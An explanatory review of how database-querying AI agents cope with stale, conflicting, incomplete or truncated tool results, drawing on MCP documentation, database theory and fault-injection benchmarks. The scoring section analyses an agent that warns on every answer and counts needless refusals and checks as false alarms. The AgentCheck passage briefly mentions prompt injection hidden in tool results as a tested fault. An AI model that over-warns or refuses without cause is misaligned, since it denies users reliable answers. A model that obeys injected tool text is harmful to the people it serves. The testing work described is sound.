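# How language-model agents that query databases cope with stale, conflicting, incomplete or truncated data

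## How an agent queries a database, and four ways the data can mislead it

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly calls software tools and reads their results until it gives an answer or completes a task. Many agents can query a company database. An employee types a question in plain English, and the agent finds the right tables, writes the query and reports the result. Some of these agents are already heavily used. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) mentions Uber's QueryGPT, which handles over 1.2 million queries a month, and an in-house agent that thousands of OpenAI employees use to query 70,000 datasets.

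The data an agent receives may be out of date, contradict other records, lack rows, or be cut off before reaching the agent. Often nothing in the result shows the problem, and an answer based on that data looks the same as a correct one.

### The loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps OpenAI's coding agent follows, which are much the same for an agent that queries a database. The harness is the software that runs the model's tool calls and controls how much of each result the model sees. It assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's question. The model responds with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request to outside software. The harness executes any tool call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and runs the model again, repeating this until the model replies to the user instead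 of making another call.

The model never accesses the database directly. It has only the text the harness gives it, which must fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) the model can process at once. A long query result uses up that space. Bolin explains that when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items. Rows from early in a long task may therefore remain only in condensed form.

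Some tools accept a query in SQL, the standard language of relational databases. Others are search endpoints, which build the query from a few named values, such as a customer and a date range. The simplest harness that Ma and colleagues tested gives the model four tools: one lists the tables in a database, one runs a query, one executes Python code, and one returns the answer and ends the run. Many agents connect to tools and data sources through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its specification page for tool calls, *Tools* (2026), lists database queries as a typical use. A call contains the tool's name and arguments, and the result contains the content and an `isError` flag for reporting failure.

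### One question, four wrong answers

In an invented example, a manager asks an agent on 1 December what Larkfield Dental ordered in November and what its current balance is. The agent has one tool that searches orders and another that looks up a balance. Larkfield owed nothing at the start of November, placed five orders during the month, and paid $800 on the morning of 1 December. The table gives the results with sound data and with each defect in turn.

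| Data | Orders returned | Balance returned | Agent's answer | Clue in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1041 ($400), 1047 ($250), 1052 ($600), 1058 ($150), 1063 ($300) | $900 | Five orders, $1,700; owes $900 | |
| Stale | The same five | $1,700 | Five orders, $1,700; owes $1,700 | An old timestamp, if the tool returns one |
| Conflicting | 1041, 1052, 1058, 1063, with 1047 marked as cancelled | $650 | Four orders, $1,450; owes $650 | None, until the agent queries a second system |
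| Incomplete | 1041, 1047, 1052, 1058 | $600 | Four orders, $1,400; owes $600 | None |
| Truncated | 1063, 1058, 1052 | $900 | Three orders, $1,050; owes $900 | The number of rows equals the tool's limit |

Stale data were once correct, but the world or the source system has since changed. They usually come from a copy. A company may send its reporting queries to a replica, a second copy of the database that receives updates after a delay. Many kinds of software also keep caches, which store recent results to avoid repeating requests. Here the balance tool reads a replica that last updated overnight, before Larkfield's payment.

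MCP has its own cache. Under *TTL for List Results*, an accepted proposal by McCaffrey (2026), a server attaches a lifetime in milliseconds to certain results, and the client (the software on the agent's side) treats a result as fresh until its lifetime runs out. The lifetime is only an estimate, since the server may change the data sooner, and a client that fails to fetch a new copy may keep using the old one. The standard's Python library has the cache on by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, and an identical request within the lifetime never reaches the server. These rules apply to lists, such as lists of tools, and to reads of a single resource (a file or record that a server exposes), but not to the results of tool calls. A tool result can carry a modification time, but Model Context Protocol makes that optional, and without one the agent sees $1,700 with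 no date attached.

Conflicting data are two or more records that cannot all be true of the same thing at the same time. They are common where several systems describe the same customers. One of the six companies that Ma and colleagues studied, a maker of project-management software, kept its customers in one database, its sales accounts in Salesforce and its invoices in a third system. The names in these systems matched only loosely. For example, one system might have "IBM" and another "International Business Machines". In the Larkfield case, a clerk cancelled order 1047 in the sales system by mistake, while the billing system still lists it as invoiced. An agent that queries both systems will find the disagreement, but to resolve it the agent needs to know which is the system of record, the source that the company treats as authoritative for that fact.

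When an agent reads both a stale copy of a record and a fresh one, it has conflicting data. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), a test built on simulated office records, includes such a case. A revised memo corrects a count of interviews from 43 to 34, but the matching entry in Notion, a shared workspace program, stays at 32 until someone updates it.

Data are incomplete when rows or values that should be in the database are missing. This can happen because an import fails, a form leaves a field empty, or a report arrives late. Larkfield placed order 1063 through a web shop whose overnight transfer failed, so the order never reached the database, and the query returns the same result as if Larkfield had placed only four orders. Gaps between Larkfield's order numbers don't reveal the missing order, because other customers' orders would create gaps anyway. An empty field can be as hard to spot as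 a missing row. If order 1063 had arrived without its amount, a list of the rows would show the blank, but SQL's `SUM` function skips blanks and would return $1,400 with no sign that an amount is missing.

When a record arrives late, other figures calculated from the data can also be wrong. *Where Should the Code Go?* (2026) gives a stock-keeping example. A shop starts with two units, receives five at time 1 and faces a demand for six at time 2, but the report of the delivery arrives only at time 4. Reconstructing the stock from the reports available at time 3 gives no units in stock and four lost sales. Repeating the reconstruction at time 4, with the delivery report included, gives one unit in stock and no lost sales.

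Truncation is the loss of part of a result on its way to the model, although the database holds all of it. The cut may come from the database service, the tool or the harness. Supabase's *Fetch data*, the documentation of a hosted database service, gives a default maximum of 1,000 rows per request. Further along, Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* puts the default cap on tool responses in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, at 25,000 tokens. In the four-tool harness of Ma and colleagues, the model gets the first 10,000 characters of a large result together with the location of a file that holds the rest, so the cut is visible and the agent can undo it. The order search in the Larkfield example stops at three rows, newest first, and gives no such notice. (Real limits are usually higher.)

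Incomplete and truncated data can look exactly the same to an agent, because in both cases some orders are missing. The agent can retrieve truncated rows with another request, but if the import lost order 1063, no query to this database will return it. An agent that can write SQL may also avoid truncation by having the database add up the orders and return the total as a single row, but that total will still omit any order the database never received.

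### Silent and explicit failures

An explicit failure is a tool result that contains an error signal, such as an error code. A silent failure is a tool result that has no error signal and looks valid, but is wrong or incomplete for the task.

MCP gives tools a good way to report explicit failures. If an agent tries to book a flight for a past date, the tool can set `isError` to true and add a message that the date must be in the future, and the model can correct the date and try again. Malformed requests and calls to unknown tools produce a protocol error instead. *Errors*, a Model Context Protocol guide for programmers, says the model never sees these errors, but the specification allows the client to pass them on.

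All four defective results in the table would arrive with `isError` set to false, because the query ran and returned what it found within its limits. Format checks would not catch the defects either. A tool may declare the format of its output, and Model Context Protocol recommends that clients check results against that declaration, but balances of $1,700 and $900 would both pass. A clue such as a suspicious row count is not flagged as an error, so it helps only if the agent notices it and draws the right conclusion.

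### Pages, cursors and counts

Pagination delivers a long result in pages, each of which the caller must request. The oldest method uses a limit, which sets the page size, and an offset, which sets how many rows to skip. The agent asks for the first three orders, then skips three and asks for three more. For Larkfield, the second page would hold only orders 1047 and 1041, and a page with fewer than three orders suggests that the list has ended.

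This goes wrong if the data change between requests. JSON:API's *"Cursor Pagination" Profile*, part of a convention for web interfaces, explains that deleting an item from an earlier page moves every later item forward by one, so the client skips an item. An addition can make an item appear twice. If someone deleted order 1063 after the agent had fetched the first page, order 1047 would move up into third place, and the second page would begin with 1041. The agent would never receive 1047, even though it had asked for every page.

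A cursor replaces the offset with a token that marks a place in the list. Under Model Context Protocol's *Pagination*, the server sends a page of results and, if there are more, a `nextCursor`. The client returns this token unchanged to get the next page. It must not interpret the token or make one up, and it should treat a missing `nextCursor` as the end of the list. The server sets the page size. The guide to the Model Context Protocol Python library gives the example of a catalogue of 100 books in pages of ten. The first request returns books 1 to 10 and the cursor "10", the next returns books 11 to 20 and the cursor "20", and the tenth page comes with no cursor. The responses include no count or total, so the missing cursor is the only sign that the list has ended, and a client that ignores cursors gets only the first ten books without an error.

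How well a cursor handles changing data depends on what its token represents. In the book example, the token is an offset written as text, so a deletion would cause the same skip as before. A token tied to the last item delivered would avoid that. But McCaffrey warns that MCP doesn't guarantee consistency across pages, and that clients may find duplicates or gaps. A client that needs a consistent list should start again from the first page.

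Model Context Protocol's pagination does not cover Larkfield's orders, because the agent gets them by calling a tool. The specification lists four operations that support pagination: listing tools, resources, resource templates and prompts. The standard tool result has no `nextCursor`. It does have a field that reads "complete", which is easy to misread as meaning that all the rows are there. It means only that the call has finished and does not need more input from the user.

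The tool's designer therefore decides whether and how business data is split into pages. Anthropic advises tool builders to add pagination or filters to tools with long outputs and to include instructions for the agent when they truncate, but MCP requires neither. *Stratum* (2026), a memory system for coding agents, attaches the page number, the number of pages and a "has more" field to every response, so that no tool cuts its output silently.

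An agent can use a total count to detect missing rows. If it receives three rows and the total is five, two are missing. But some totals are estimates. PostgREST's manual *Pagination and Count* distinguishes an exact count from a "planned" one, which relies on the database's own statistics and may give 7 where the true number is 28. PostgREST, a program that puts a web interface on a PostgreSQL database, can also count exactly up to a set threshold and use the planned count beyond it. Even an exact count covers only what the database holds. If the import lost order 1063, the count is four, and the four rows the agent received appear to be the full list.

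### When the agent can also write

An agent with permission to change records may act on a wrong figure before a person can check it. If the manager had asked the agent to collect Larkfield's balance, it would have used the stale figure and charged $1,700, which is $800 too much. The billing system would then have recorded that charge, and the next query could have used it as data. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated computer-parts retailer that includes conflicting timestamps, incomplete records and unsignalled page limits as ordinary enterprise noise. The paper lists incorrect refunds among the errors that models make there.

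For agents that only need to answer questions, Anthropic recommends connecting Claude Code through a read-only database user, so its queries can't modify anything. If an agent needs to act, the Model Context Protocol recommends having a person who can refuse its tool calls. However, that person sees the same $1,700 as the agent and won't know how old the figure is unless the tool shows it.

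## What can be concluded from defective data, and what counts as a right answer

When a query for Larkfield Dental's November orders returns four rows, the agent can report that it found four orders. To report that Larkfield placed only four, it has to assume that no orders are missing from the result. Database researchers have studied such assumptions since the 1970s, and their work shows which answers defective data can support. This also matters for testing, because it is unfair to test an agent on answers that nobody could have worked out from the data it had.

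### Closed and open worlds

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named two basic assumptions about missing facts. Under the closed-world assumption, a fact that is neither in the database nor implied by it is false. Under the open-world assumption, it is unknown. The closed-world assumption suits an airline database. If the database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, one can conclude that the flight does not connect those cities.

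Reiter's other example has four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C). The table records that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer to "Who does not teach B?" is c and d. Under the open-world assumption, the query returns no one, because the table contains no negative facts. Storing them would take eight more entries here, and in a real database they would far outnumber the positive ones. The closed-world assumption makes storing them unnecessary, but it is reliable only if the database has no gaps in what it covers. It also fails when a database records an alternative, such as "a or b placed the order". The database can't prove that a placed the order or that b did, so the assumption makes both false, which contradicts the record.

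A SQL count relies on the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not in the database as false, so it returns four if it finds four rows. Some answers hold even if rows are missing. One order shows that Larkfield ordered something in November, and finding more orders would not change that. If the four rows are correct, "at least four orders, worth at least $1,400" is also safe. "Exactly four", "the largest order was $600" and "Larkfield never ordered gloves" all depend on having every row.

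In *Completeness Information and Its Application to Query Processing* (1986), Motro pointed out that assuming a closed world for a whole database is often unrealistic, and proposed storing information about which parts are complete so that a system can tell whether its answer to a particular query is complete. In *Obtaining Complete Answers from Incomplete Databases* (1996), Levy recast this as the question of whether updates that add rows to the incomplete parts could change the answer. Suppose Larkfield's supplier knows that its telephone orders are complete but its web orders are not. It can then rely on a total of telephone orders but not on a total of all orders.

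*Relative information completeness* describes a middle ground between the open and closed worlds, in which a database is checked for completeness for a query against master data, a reference set that limits what can be missing. For instance, if a master list contains 50 shops and each must file one report a day, a day with 49 reports is missing one. Larkfield has no such list for its orders, since a customer may place any number of them.

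### Nulls, and a filter that loses a row

SQL marks a missing value with a null. Edgar Codd, who devised the relational model behind SQL databases, made one of the first proposals for nulls and a three-valued logic to go with them, according to *A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020). A comparison with a null is "unknown" rather than true or false, and a SQL filter keeps only the rows for which its condition is true.

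Take three invented orders:

| Order | Status |
|---|---|
| 2001 | shipped |
| 2002 | pending |
| 2003 | null |

A manager asks which orders have not shipped, and the agent filters on `status <> 'shipped'`, where `<>` means "not equal". The database returns only order 2002. The opposite filter, `status = 'shipped'`, returns only order 2001. Order 2003 appears in neither list because its status is missing (`NULL`). If the agent reports that one order has not shipped, it has treated the list as complete, although the number of unshipped orders could be one or two. The result doesn't show that an order was left out. The agent could detect this by counting all the orders, since the total is three and the two filters return only two, and it could find order 2003 with the condition `status IS NULL`.

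The agent would still need to know what the null means. A standard SQL null may mean that a value exists but is unknown, or that no value applies, as *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014) explains. If order 2003 is for a software licence that never ships, its status is not missing. *Time to Move on* (2026) cites a survey of database practitioners that identified 23 uses of null. The paper also argues that SQL could drop three-valued logic and still express every query it can now. That might make queries easier to read, but an agent would still have to find out why a field is blank.

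### Certain answers

*Incomplete Information in Relational Databases* (Imieliński and Lipski, 1984) treats a table with nulls as representing a set of possible complete tables, one for each way of filling in the nulls. An answer is certain if it holds in all of them. In the paper's example, Smith supplies an unknown quantity of nails, Brown supplies an unknown quantity of bolts, and Jones supplies 40,000 nuts. When the query is who supplies at least 30,000 items, Jones is a certain answer, while Smith and Brown are only possible ones.

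Imieliński and Lipski require a system that answers queries from such tables to be safe, meaning it never produces an incorrect conclusion, and complete, meaning it produces every valid conclusion its query language can express. Safety alone is not enough, because an agent that declined every question would be safe without being useful.

How a table represents missing values affects what can be concluded from it. If the same unknown person teaches the databases course on Monday and Thursday, two ordinary nulls don't record that it is one person, but writing *x* in both places does. Imieliński and Lipski show that with such labelled nulls, ordinary query evaluation works correctly for many queries, including joins between tables, as long as the filters contain no negation.

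*A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* cites earlier work showing that SQL can miss certain answers and return answers that are not certain. It misses one in the orders above. If every order has a status, the condition `status = 'shipped' OR status <> 'shipped'` must hold for order 2003, yet SQL leaves that order out.

The opposite error can arise in a database with one unpaid invoice whose customer field is blank. A search for customers with no unpaid invoice, written with SQL's `NOT EXISTS`, returns every customer, including the one who owes the money. The same search written with `NOT IN` returns nobody. An agent could run either version without getting an error message.

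Libkin argues in *Certain Answers as Objects and Knowledge* that the standard definition of certain answers can give results that are counterintuitive or simply wrong. If Larkfield's order 1063 had arrived without an amount, no single amount would be certain, so a list of certain order-and-amount pairs would omit the order, even though the database shows that it exists. An agent that answers in sentences can report "order 1063, amount unknown", which is more useful than leaving the order out.

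### Conflicting balances

A similar approach works for records that contradict each other. Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki (1999), in *Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases*, defined an answer as consistent if every repair of the database gives it. A repair is a version of the database that obeys its rules and differs as little as possible from the original. If the rule is that each customer has one balance, a repair keeps one balance per customer and deletes the others.

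Suppose customer A owes $100 according to one record and $160 according to another, and customer B owes $50. What do they owe altogether?

| Method | Total |
|---|---|
| Add all three rows | $310 |
| Leave out customer A | $50 |
| Average customer A's two balances | $180 |
| Keep one of customer A's balances | $150 or $210 |

If one of A's two records is right, the first three totals are all wrong. A plain SQL `SUM` gives $310. For totals like this, *Scalar aggregation in inconsistent databases* (Arenas, Bertossi and colleagues, 2003) proposes returning a range, here $150 to $210. This loses a little information, because the range includes $180, which is not a possible total. But listing every possible total soon becomes impractical. Thirty customers with two balances each give over a billion combinations, whereas the range takes only two sums, one of the lower balances and one of the higher.

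A range may be enough to settle the question. Arenas and colleagues describe an election in which one county reported two different counts for each candidate. Brown's total is either 843 or 862, and Green's is either 754 or 831, so Brown wins whichever counts are right. Similarly, an agent can confirm that A and B together owe less than $250 without resolving the conflict, but it can't tell whether they owe less than $200.

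Discarding the conflicting records would lose information. Arenas and colleagues ask which counties gave Brown more than 400 votes. Both counts recorded for county A, 541 and 560, exceed 400, but deleting the conflicting rows would remove county A from the database.

The range for A and B depends on what counts as a repair. Wijsen's *Foundations of Query Answering on Inconsistent Databases* discusses a table in which supplier S2 has a status of 10 in one row and 15 in another, while S1 has 20. S2's status is lower than S1's either way. But the two S2 rows might belong to different suppliers, one of them recorded under the wrong supplier number, so there may be two suppliers or three. Likewise, "customer A" might be two customers whose records were merged by mistake. They would owe $100 and $160, and $310 would be correct after all. The true balance could also be a third figure that is in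 neither record.

Computing consistent answers can be slow. Wijsen reports that even for common kinds of queries and rules, the general problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every database. For some queries, though, a single ordinary SQL query can compute the consistent answers. Amezian El Khalfioui and Wijsen extend this work to totals, counts and similar calculations in *Computing Consistent Least Upper Bounds in Aggregate Logic*.

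### Finding the current value

Sometimes conflicting values were all correct at some point, and the task is to find the latest. *Determining the Currency of Data* (Fan, Geerts and Wijsen, 2012) cites an estimate that 2% of the records in a customer file become obsolete each month. Dates are often missing or imprecise, so Fan and colleagues instead use rules about how the data can change.

In an example from Fan and colleagues, a company has several undated records for an employee called Mary. Her salary is 50,000 in some and 80,000 in another. If salaries at the company never fall, 80,000 is the current one. Her current last name can be worked out from her marital status, because people go from single to married and never back to single, and the record with the latest marital status also has the latest name. Some questions have an answer even when the order of the records is unclear. Either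 of two records could be the newest for the research department, but both give its budget as 6 million. Fan and colleagues call an answer a "certain current answer" if it is the same for every order the rules allow.

Such rules fail when the knowledge behind them is wrong, and one pay cut would break the salary rule. No such rule works for Larkfield's balance, because orders raise it and payments lower it. An agent that finds both $1,700 and $900 needs a date or a fresh reading of the billing system.

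Even a recent date may not show that a value is still correct. *CurrentClean*, a system for finding and repairing stale values, is based on the observation that values change at different rates. A week-old account balance may be wrong even though a postal address of the same age is probably still right.

### Weighing several sources

An agent with many sources could take a vote among them. Research on truth discovery tries to improve on voting by estimating how reliable each source is. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) gives an example in which three sources list where five researchers work. Each source gives a different employer for one researcher, Carey (UCI, AT&T or BEA), so a vote is tied. But the source that lists UCI is right about all four of the other researchers, while one of the remaining sources is right about three and the other about two, so UCI is the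 best guess.

The calculation gives each source a weight of *nA*/(1 − *A*), where *A* is the source's accuracy and *n* is the number of possible false values. If several sources give the same value, their weights are multiplied. Dong and colleagues assume accuracies of 0.97, 0.6 and 0.4 and five false values, which gives weights of about 162 for UCI, 7.5 for AT&T and 3.3 for BEA. Each of the three employers that nobody listed gets a weight of 1. Dividing 162 by the sum of all six weights gives UCI a probability of about 92%. In practice nobody knows the accuracies beforehand, so the method estimates them from the same data, alternating between estimating which sources are accurate and which values are true.

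Multiplying weights is only valid if the sources are independent. Dong and colleagues add two sources that copied from the least accurate of the three, and a majority vote then gets three of the five researchers wrong. Shared errors are the best evidence of copying, because independent sources rarely make the same mistake, while accurate sources agree whether or not they copy. A company's systems can mislead an agent in the same way. If a dashboard and a sales report both read the replica that lacks Larkfield's payment, both will show $1,700, and their agreement is no extra evidence that the figure is right.

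According to *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015), truth discovery methods beat majority voting when the vote is tied or when only a minority of sources is correct. The gains can be small. In *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), the best method beat majority voting by 0.2, 1.4 and 3.3 percentage points of precision on three real data sets. These methods have even less evidence to use when a company has two disagreeing systems, so the one the company has designated as its system of record will usually be a better guide.

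### Ten rows from a tool that returns at most ten

Suppose a search tool returns at most 10 rows, and a query is equally likely to match any number of rows from 1 to 50. If the tool returns exactly 10 rows, the query must have matched at least 10. Of the 41 possibilities from 10 to 50, only a match of exactly 10 means that the result is complete, so the probability of truncation is 40/41, or about 98%. The average of these possibilities is 30, so the agent should expect to be missing about 20 rows.

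When a query limited to ten rows returns exactly ten, the probability that rows are missing depends heavily on how many the agent expected. If sizes from 1 to 12 were equally likely beforehand, only 10, 11 and 12 remain possible, and the probability is 2/3. But if the company has exactly ten warehouses and the query asks for all of them, ten rows is the right result. The agent also has to know the limit, which may appear only in the tool's documentation.

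If a query with a ten-row limit returns exactly ten rows, an agent that can request more rows can ask for an eleventh to find out whether the result was cut. If the query returns only seven rows, the limit removed nothing.

### What an agent can detect, and what it should do

If two situations produce the same text, no agent can use that text to tell them apart. An agent that receives a balance of $1,700 with no date has the same input whether or not Larkfield paid this morning. RITE, an experiment that corrupts tool results, excluded stale values because the agent had no way to recognise them.

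| Problem | Detectable from the result alone? | What else would help | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null in a returned row | Yes, but not its meaning | Documentation | Report the gap |
| Filter dropped a null row | No | A count of all rows, or an `IS NULL` query | Query again and list undecided rows separately |
| Conflict within one result | Yes, if the agent knows the rule | The system of record | Use that system's value, or give a range |
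| Conflict between systems | No | A second source | Check it if the answer matters, then treat as above |
| Rows missing from the database | No | A second source, an import log or an independent count | Get them elsewhere, or give a lower bound |
| Stale value | No, unless it is dated | A date or the original source | Refetch from the original source, or give the date |
| Truncation | Sometimes, from the row count | The next page or an exact count | Fetch the rest, or have the database compute the total |

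Refetching is usually the best first step when the correct data are available, but the agent must query a source that has them. Querying the same stale replica again, for example, will return the same outdated balance. If the agent can't get better data but knows the possible values, it can give a range and state what the range assumes. If every value in the range leads to the same answer, it can simply give that answer.

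Asking makes sense when a person is likely to know something the systems don't record, such as whether Larkfield cancelled order 1047. The agent should ask a specific question and show both records. It should decline when nothing limits the possible answers, or when it would have to act and a wrong figure could cause harm. An agent that finds balances of $1,700 and $900 might report both to a manager, but it shouldn't charge Larkfield until it has confirmed which is right.

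Checking every result against a second source would be impractical. How much checking is worthwhile depends on how often the data are wrong, how much effort a check takes and how much harm a mistake would do.

### Scoring an agent

Scoring is hard even when the data are sound. *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas, 2025) examines tests of systems that turn questions into SQL, which usually compare the system's query with a single reference query. But a question may have several reasonable readings. "What is the first name of the oldest person?" has no single answer if two people tie for oldest, so a test may mark a sensible response wrong. A test can also mark a wrong query right if it happens to return the same result as the reference on the test database. Renggli and colleagues recommend comparing results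 on other databases too, especially when the result is empty.

Defective data can make the true answer impossible for the agent to find. Larkfield placed five orders, but if order 1063 is missing from every source the agent can check, a fair test can't require "five" and should accept "the database shows four orders". If the web shop's records are available and the task calls for checking them, the test can reasonably require five. When the answer is a range, it should contain every possible value without being wider than the evidence requires, because a range like "between $0 and $1 million" is almost always correct but rarely useful.

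To measure the effect of a defect, a test needs a matched clean control, which is the same task run with correct data. Otherwise a failure might only mean that the task was too hard. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, each once with correct data and once with a defect that it could detect and repair. It solves 80 tasks with correct data, 60 with the defect, and 56 both times.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
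|---|---|---|
| Retention | Success with the defect divided by success on the clean control | 60/80 = 75% |
| Failure rate among tasks solved on clean data | Share of those tasks that the agent fails with the defect | 24/80 = 30% |
| Detection rate | Share of defective runs in which the agent identifies the problem | 50/100 = 50% |
| Repair rate | Share of defective runs in which the agent obtains the correct data and completes the task | 40/100 = 40% |
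| False-alarm rate | Share of clean runs with a warning, refusal or needless check | 10/100 = 10% |

The failure rate is 30%, although retention fell by only 25%, because the agent also solved four tasks with the defect that it had failed with correct data. Language models' answers vary from run to run, so the defect may not have caused all 24 failures. A second run with correct data would measure this variation. If the agent failed 8 of the 80 tasks on that run, ordinary variation would account for about 10 of the 30 percentage points.

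Retention also doesn't show how good the agent was to begin with. An agent that drops from 10 solved tasks to 9 retains 90%, while one that drops from 90 to 72 retains only 80% but still solves eight times as many.

A high detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Suppose two agents each answer 1,000 questions, 50 of them from defective data. One agent warns only when it finds a reason to. The other adds "these data may be wrong" to every answer, so it flags all 50 defective cases but also raises 950 false alarms.

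| | Always warns | Warns selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Defects flagged | 50 of 50 (100%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| False alarms | 950 of 950 (100%) | 19 of 950 (2%) |
| Warnings that are correct | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 40 of 59 (68%) |

In a test with only defective data, the agent that always warns would outscore the other agent by 100% to 80%, even though its warnings are useless. A user already knows that about 5% of answers rest on defective data, and the chance is still 5% after a warning. Either including clean runs or requiring the agent to name the specific defect would reveal the problem.

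The selective agent's warnings also appear more reliable when more of the runs use defective data. If half of the 1,000 questions used defective data and the agent's rates stayed the same, it would flag 400 defects and raise 10 false alarms. About 98% of its warnings would then be correct, compared with 68% when one question in twenty has a defect.

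## Experiments that corrupt one tool result

The most direct way to learn what an agent does with bad data is to give it some deliberately. An experimenter runs the agent with working tools, records every tool result, and then runs the agent again with the same results except for one. The first run is the matched clean control. In the Larkfield Dental example, the only change in the second run would be that the balance tool returned $1,700 instead of $900. Because the experimenter knows which value is wrong and where it entered, a change in the agent's answer is easier to explain than it would be in a live company system.

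### Recording, replaying and changing a run

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes open-source software that runs this kind of experiment on agents that use MCP. The software sits between the agent and its tools. During a first run without faults, it stores each result along with the tool's name, the arguments and the call's position. During the second run, it returns the stored result whenever the agent makes the same call, but alters the result at one chosen point. If the altered result leads the agent to make a new call, the software passes that call to the real tool. A third run can repeat the fault with a proposed fix in place.

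The software comes with 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. Four of the faults are execution faults: timeouts, server errors, refused permissions and renamed fields. Another four affect data quality: a stale value, contradictory values from two tools, a result that answers a different question, and an empty result with no error. The rest are security faults, such as an instruction hidden in a tool result.

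Fixed rules, not a language model, decide whether an agent passes. After a timeout, the agent must acknowledge the failure and not make up a value. If a value is stale, the agent must warn that it may be out of date. If values contradict each other, the agent must report the conflict instead of picking one.

Mazumder and Lia tested four models in five configurations. All four models used ReAct, a method in which the model writes out its reasoning between tool calls, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was also tested with plain tool calling.

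| Agent | Execution faults (of 40) | Stale (of 10) | Contradictory (of 10) | Off-topic (of 10) | Empty (of 10) | Security faults (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain | 40 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 37 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReAct | 40 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 35 | 89 |
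| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 38 | 77 |

On average, the agents passed 8.6 of the 10 timeout scenarios and 9.4 of the 10 with server errors. The averages for the four data-quality faults were between 4.2 and 5.2. DeepSeek did much better than the others on off-topic and empty results, but on stale data it was no better than GPT-4.1 mini.

In one scenario, a user asks for India's most recent population figure. The tool normally returns about 1.43 billion, for 2024. The altered result is 1.21 billion, from the 2011 census, and it includes the year. Llama and both Gemini agents presented the census figure as current. DeepSeek pointed out that it was old and added the 2024 estimate, and GPT-4.1 mini answered with the 2024 figure.

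The year lets an agent detect that this value is stale. Without it, an agent might still have caught the error from its training, since India's population is common knowledge, but no agent knows Larkfield's balance from training.

### What retries can repair

Mazumder and Lia then tried several fixes on Llama, the weakest agent. A wrapper that automatically repeated failed calls raised its score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10. On stale data, Llama scored 4 without the wrapper, 3 with it, and 3 with all the fixes combined. The wrapper retries only after an error message, and stale results don't produce one. The combined fixes helped more with empty results, raising the score from 1 to 7.

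The perfect score on timeouts is partly due to the experiment's design. AgentCheck breaks only one call, so a second attempt gets the real result. A real outage could last longer than the agent keeps retrying.

Although Mazumder and Lia got identical outcomes when they reran 36 scenarios, they used only ten scenarios per fault, so a difference of one or two is weak evidence. For example, Llama without any fix passed five scenarios with refused permissions and one with off-topic results in the main test, but three of each in the test of fixes.

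The gap between execution and data-quality faults is much larger than that, though it has other possible explanations. Mazumder and Lia wrote all 40 data-quality scenarios themselves, but most of the execution scenarios came from an existing benchmark, so the two sets may differ in difficulty. The researchers therefore describe their findings as a hypothesis. The scores also come only from runs with a fault, so an agent that added a warning to every answer could do well on stale data. Most of the models were small or already old when the paper appeared in July 2026.

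### One error in three versions

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, tested larger and newer models on nine e-commerce workflows already in use on an industrial platform, with tasks such as recommending products and summarising live sales broadcasts. They ran the workflows on inputs from production logs, recorded every step, and picked 167 points where a later step depended on a value.

Each point has three versions, which makes 501 test instances. In one version the value is correct, in another it is plausible but wrong, and in the third the tool reports a failure. The agent receives the recorded history up to that point and then continues on its own for up to 25 steps, so every model gets the same error after the same history. In AgentCheck, by contrast, an agent has to reach the fault through its own actions.

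In a typical silent error, a user mainly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. The profile tool returns "blockchain" as the user's interest when it should return "local sports". Other errors swap one product for a similar one or move a number into a neighbouring range.

Zhang and colleagues left out stale values because the agent had no date or earlier reading to compare them with, so RITE has no case like Larkfield's outdated balance.

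With correct values, the ten models solved between 71.6% and 82.7% of the tasks. The table shows the results for the two kinds of error, as percentages. An agent "noticed" a problem if it recognized in its reasoning that something was wrong and then acted to deal with it.

| Model | Solved, silent error | Solved, explicit failure | Retention, silent error | Noticed, silent error | Noticed, explicit failure |
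|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3 | 50.7 | 52.6 | 33.6 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.3 | 52.6 | 50.7 | 28.0 | 59.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 30.2 | 55.5 | 38.5 | 26.3 | 59.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 27.7 | 50.7 | 34.5 | 21.7 | 48.7 |
| Hy3 | 31.0 | 55.2 | 38.5 | 21.5 | 49.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.7 | 53.3 | 39.5 | 21.2 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.0 | 54.3 | 39.6 | 21.0 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 33.5 | 53.1 | 40.8 | 24.8 | 51.2 |
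| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.0 | 53.4 | 42.9 | 21.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.2 | 56.4 | 38.5 | 20.8 | 50.6 |

Every model did worse with a silent error than with an explicit failure at the same points. The two closed models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, retained the most of their performance, though this is partly because GPT-5.5 had the lowest score with correct values. Of the four Qwen models, the two smallest did slightly better with silent errors than the two largest.

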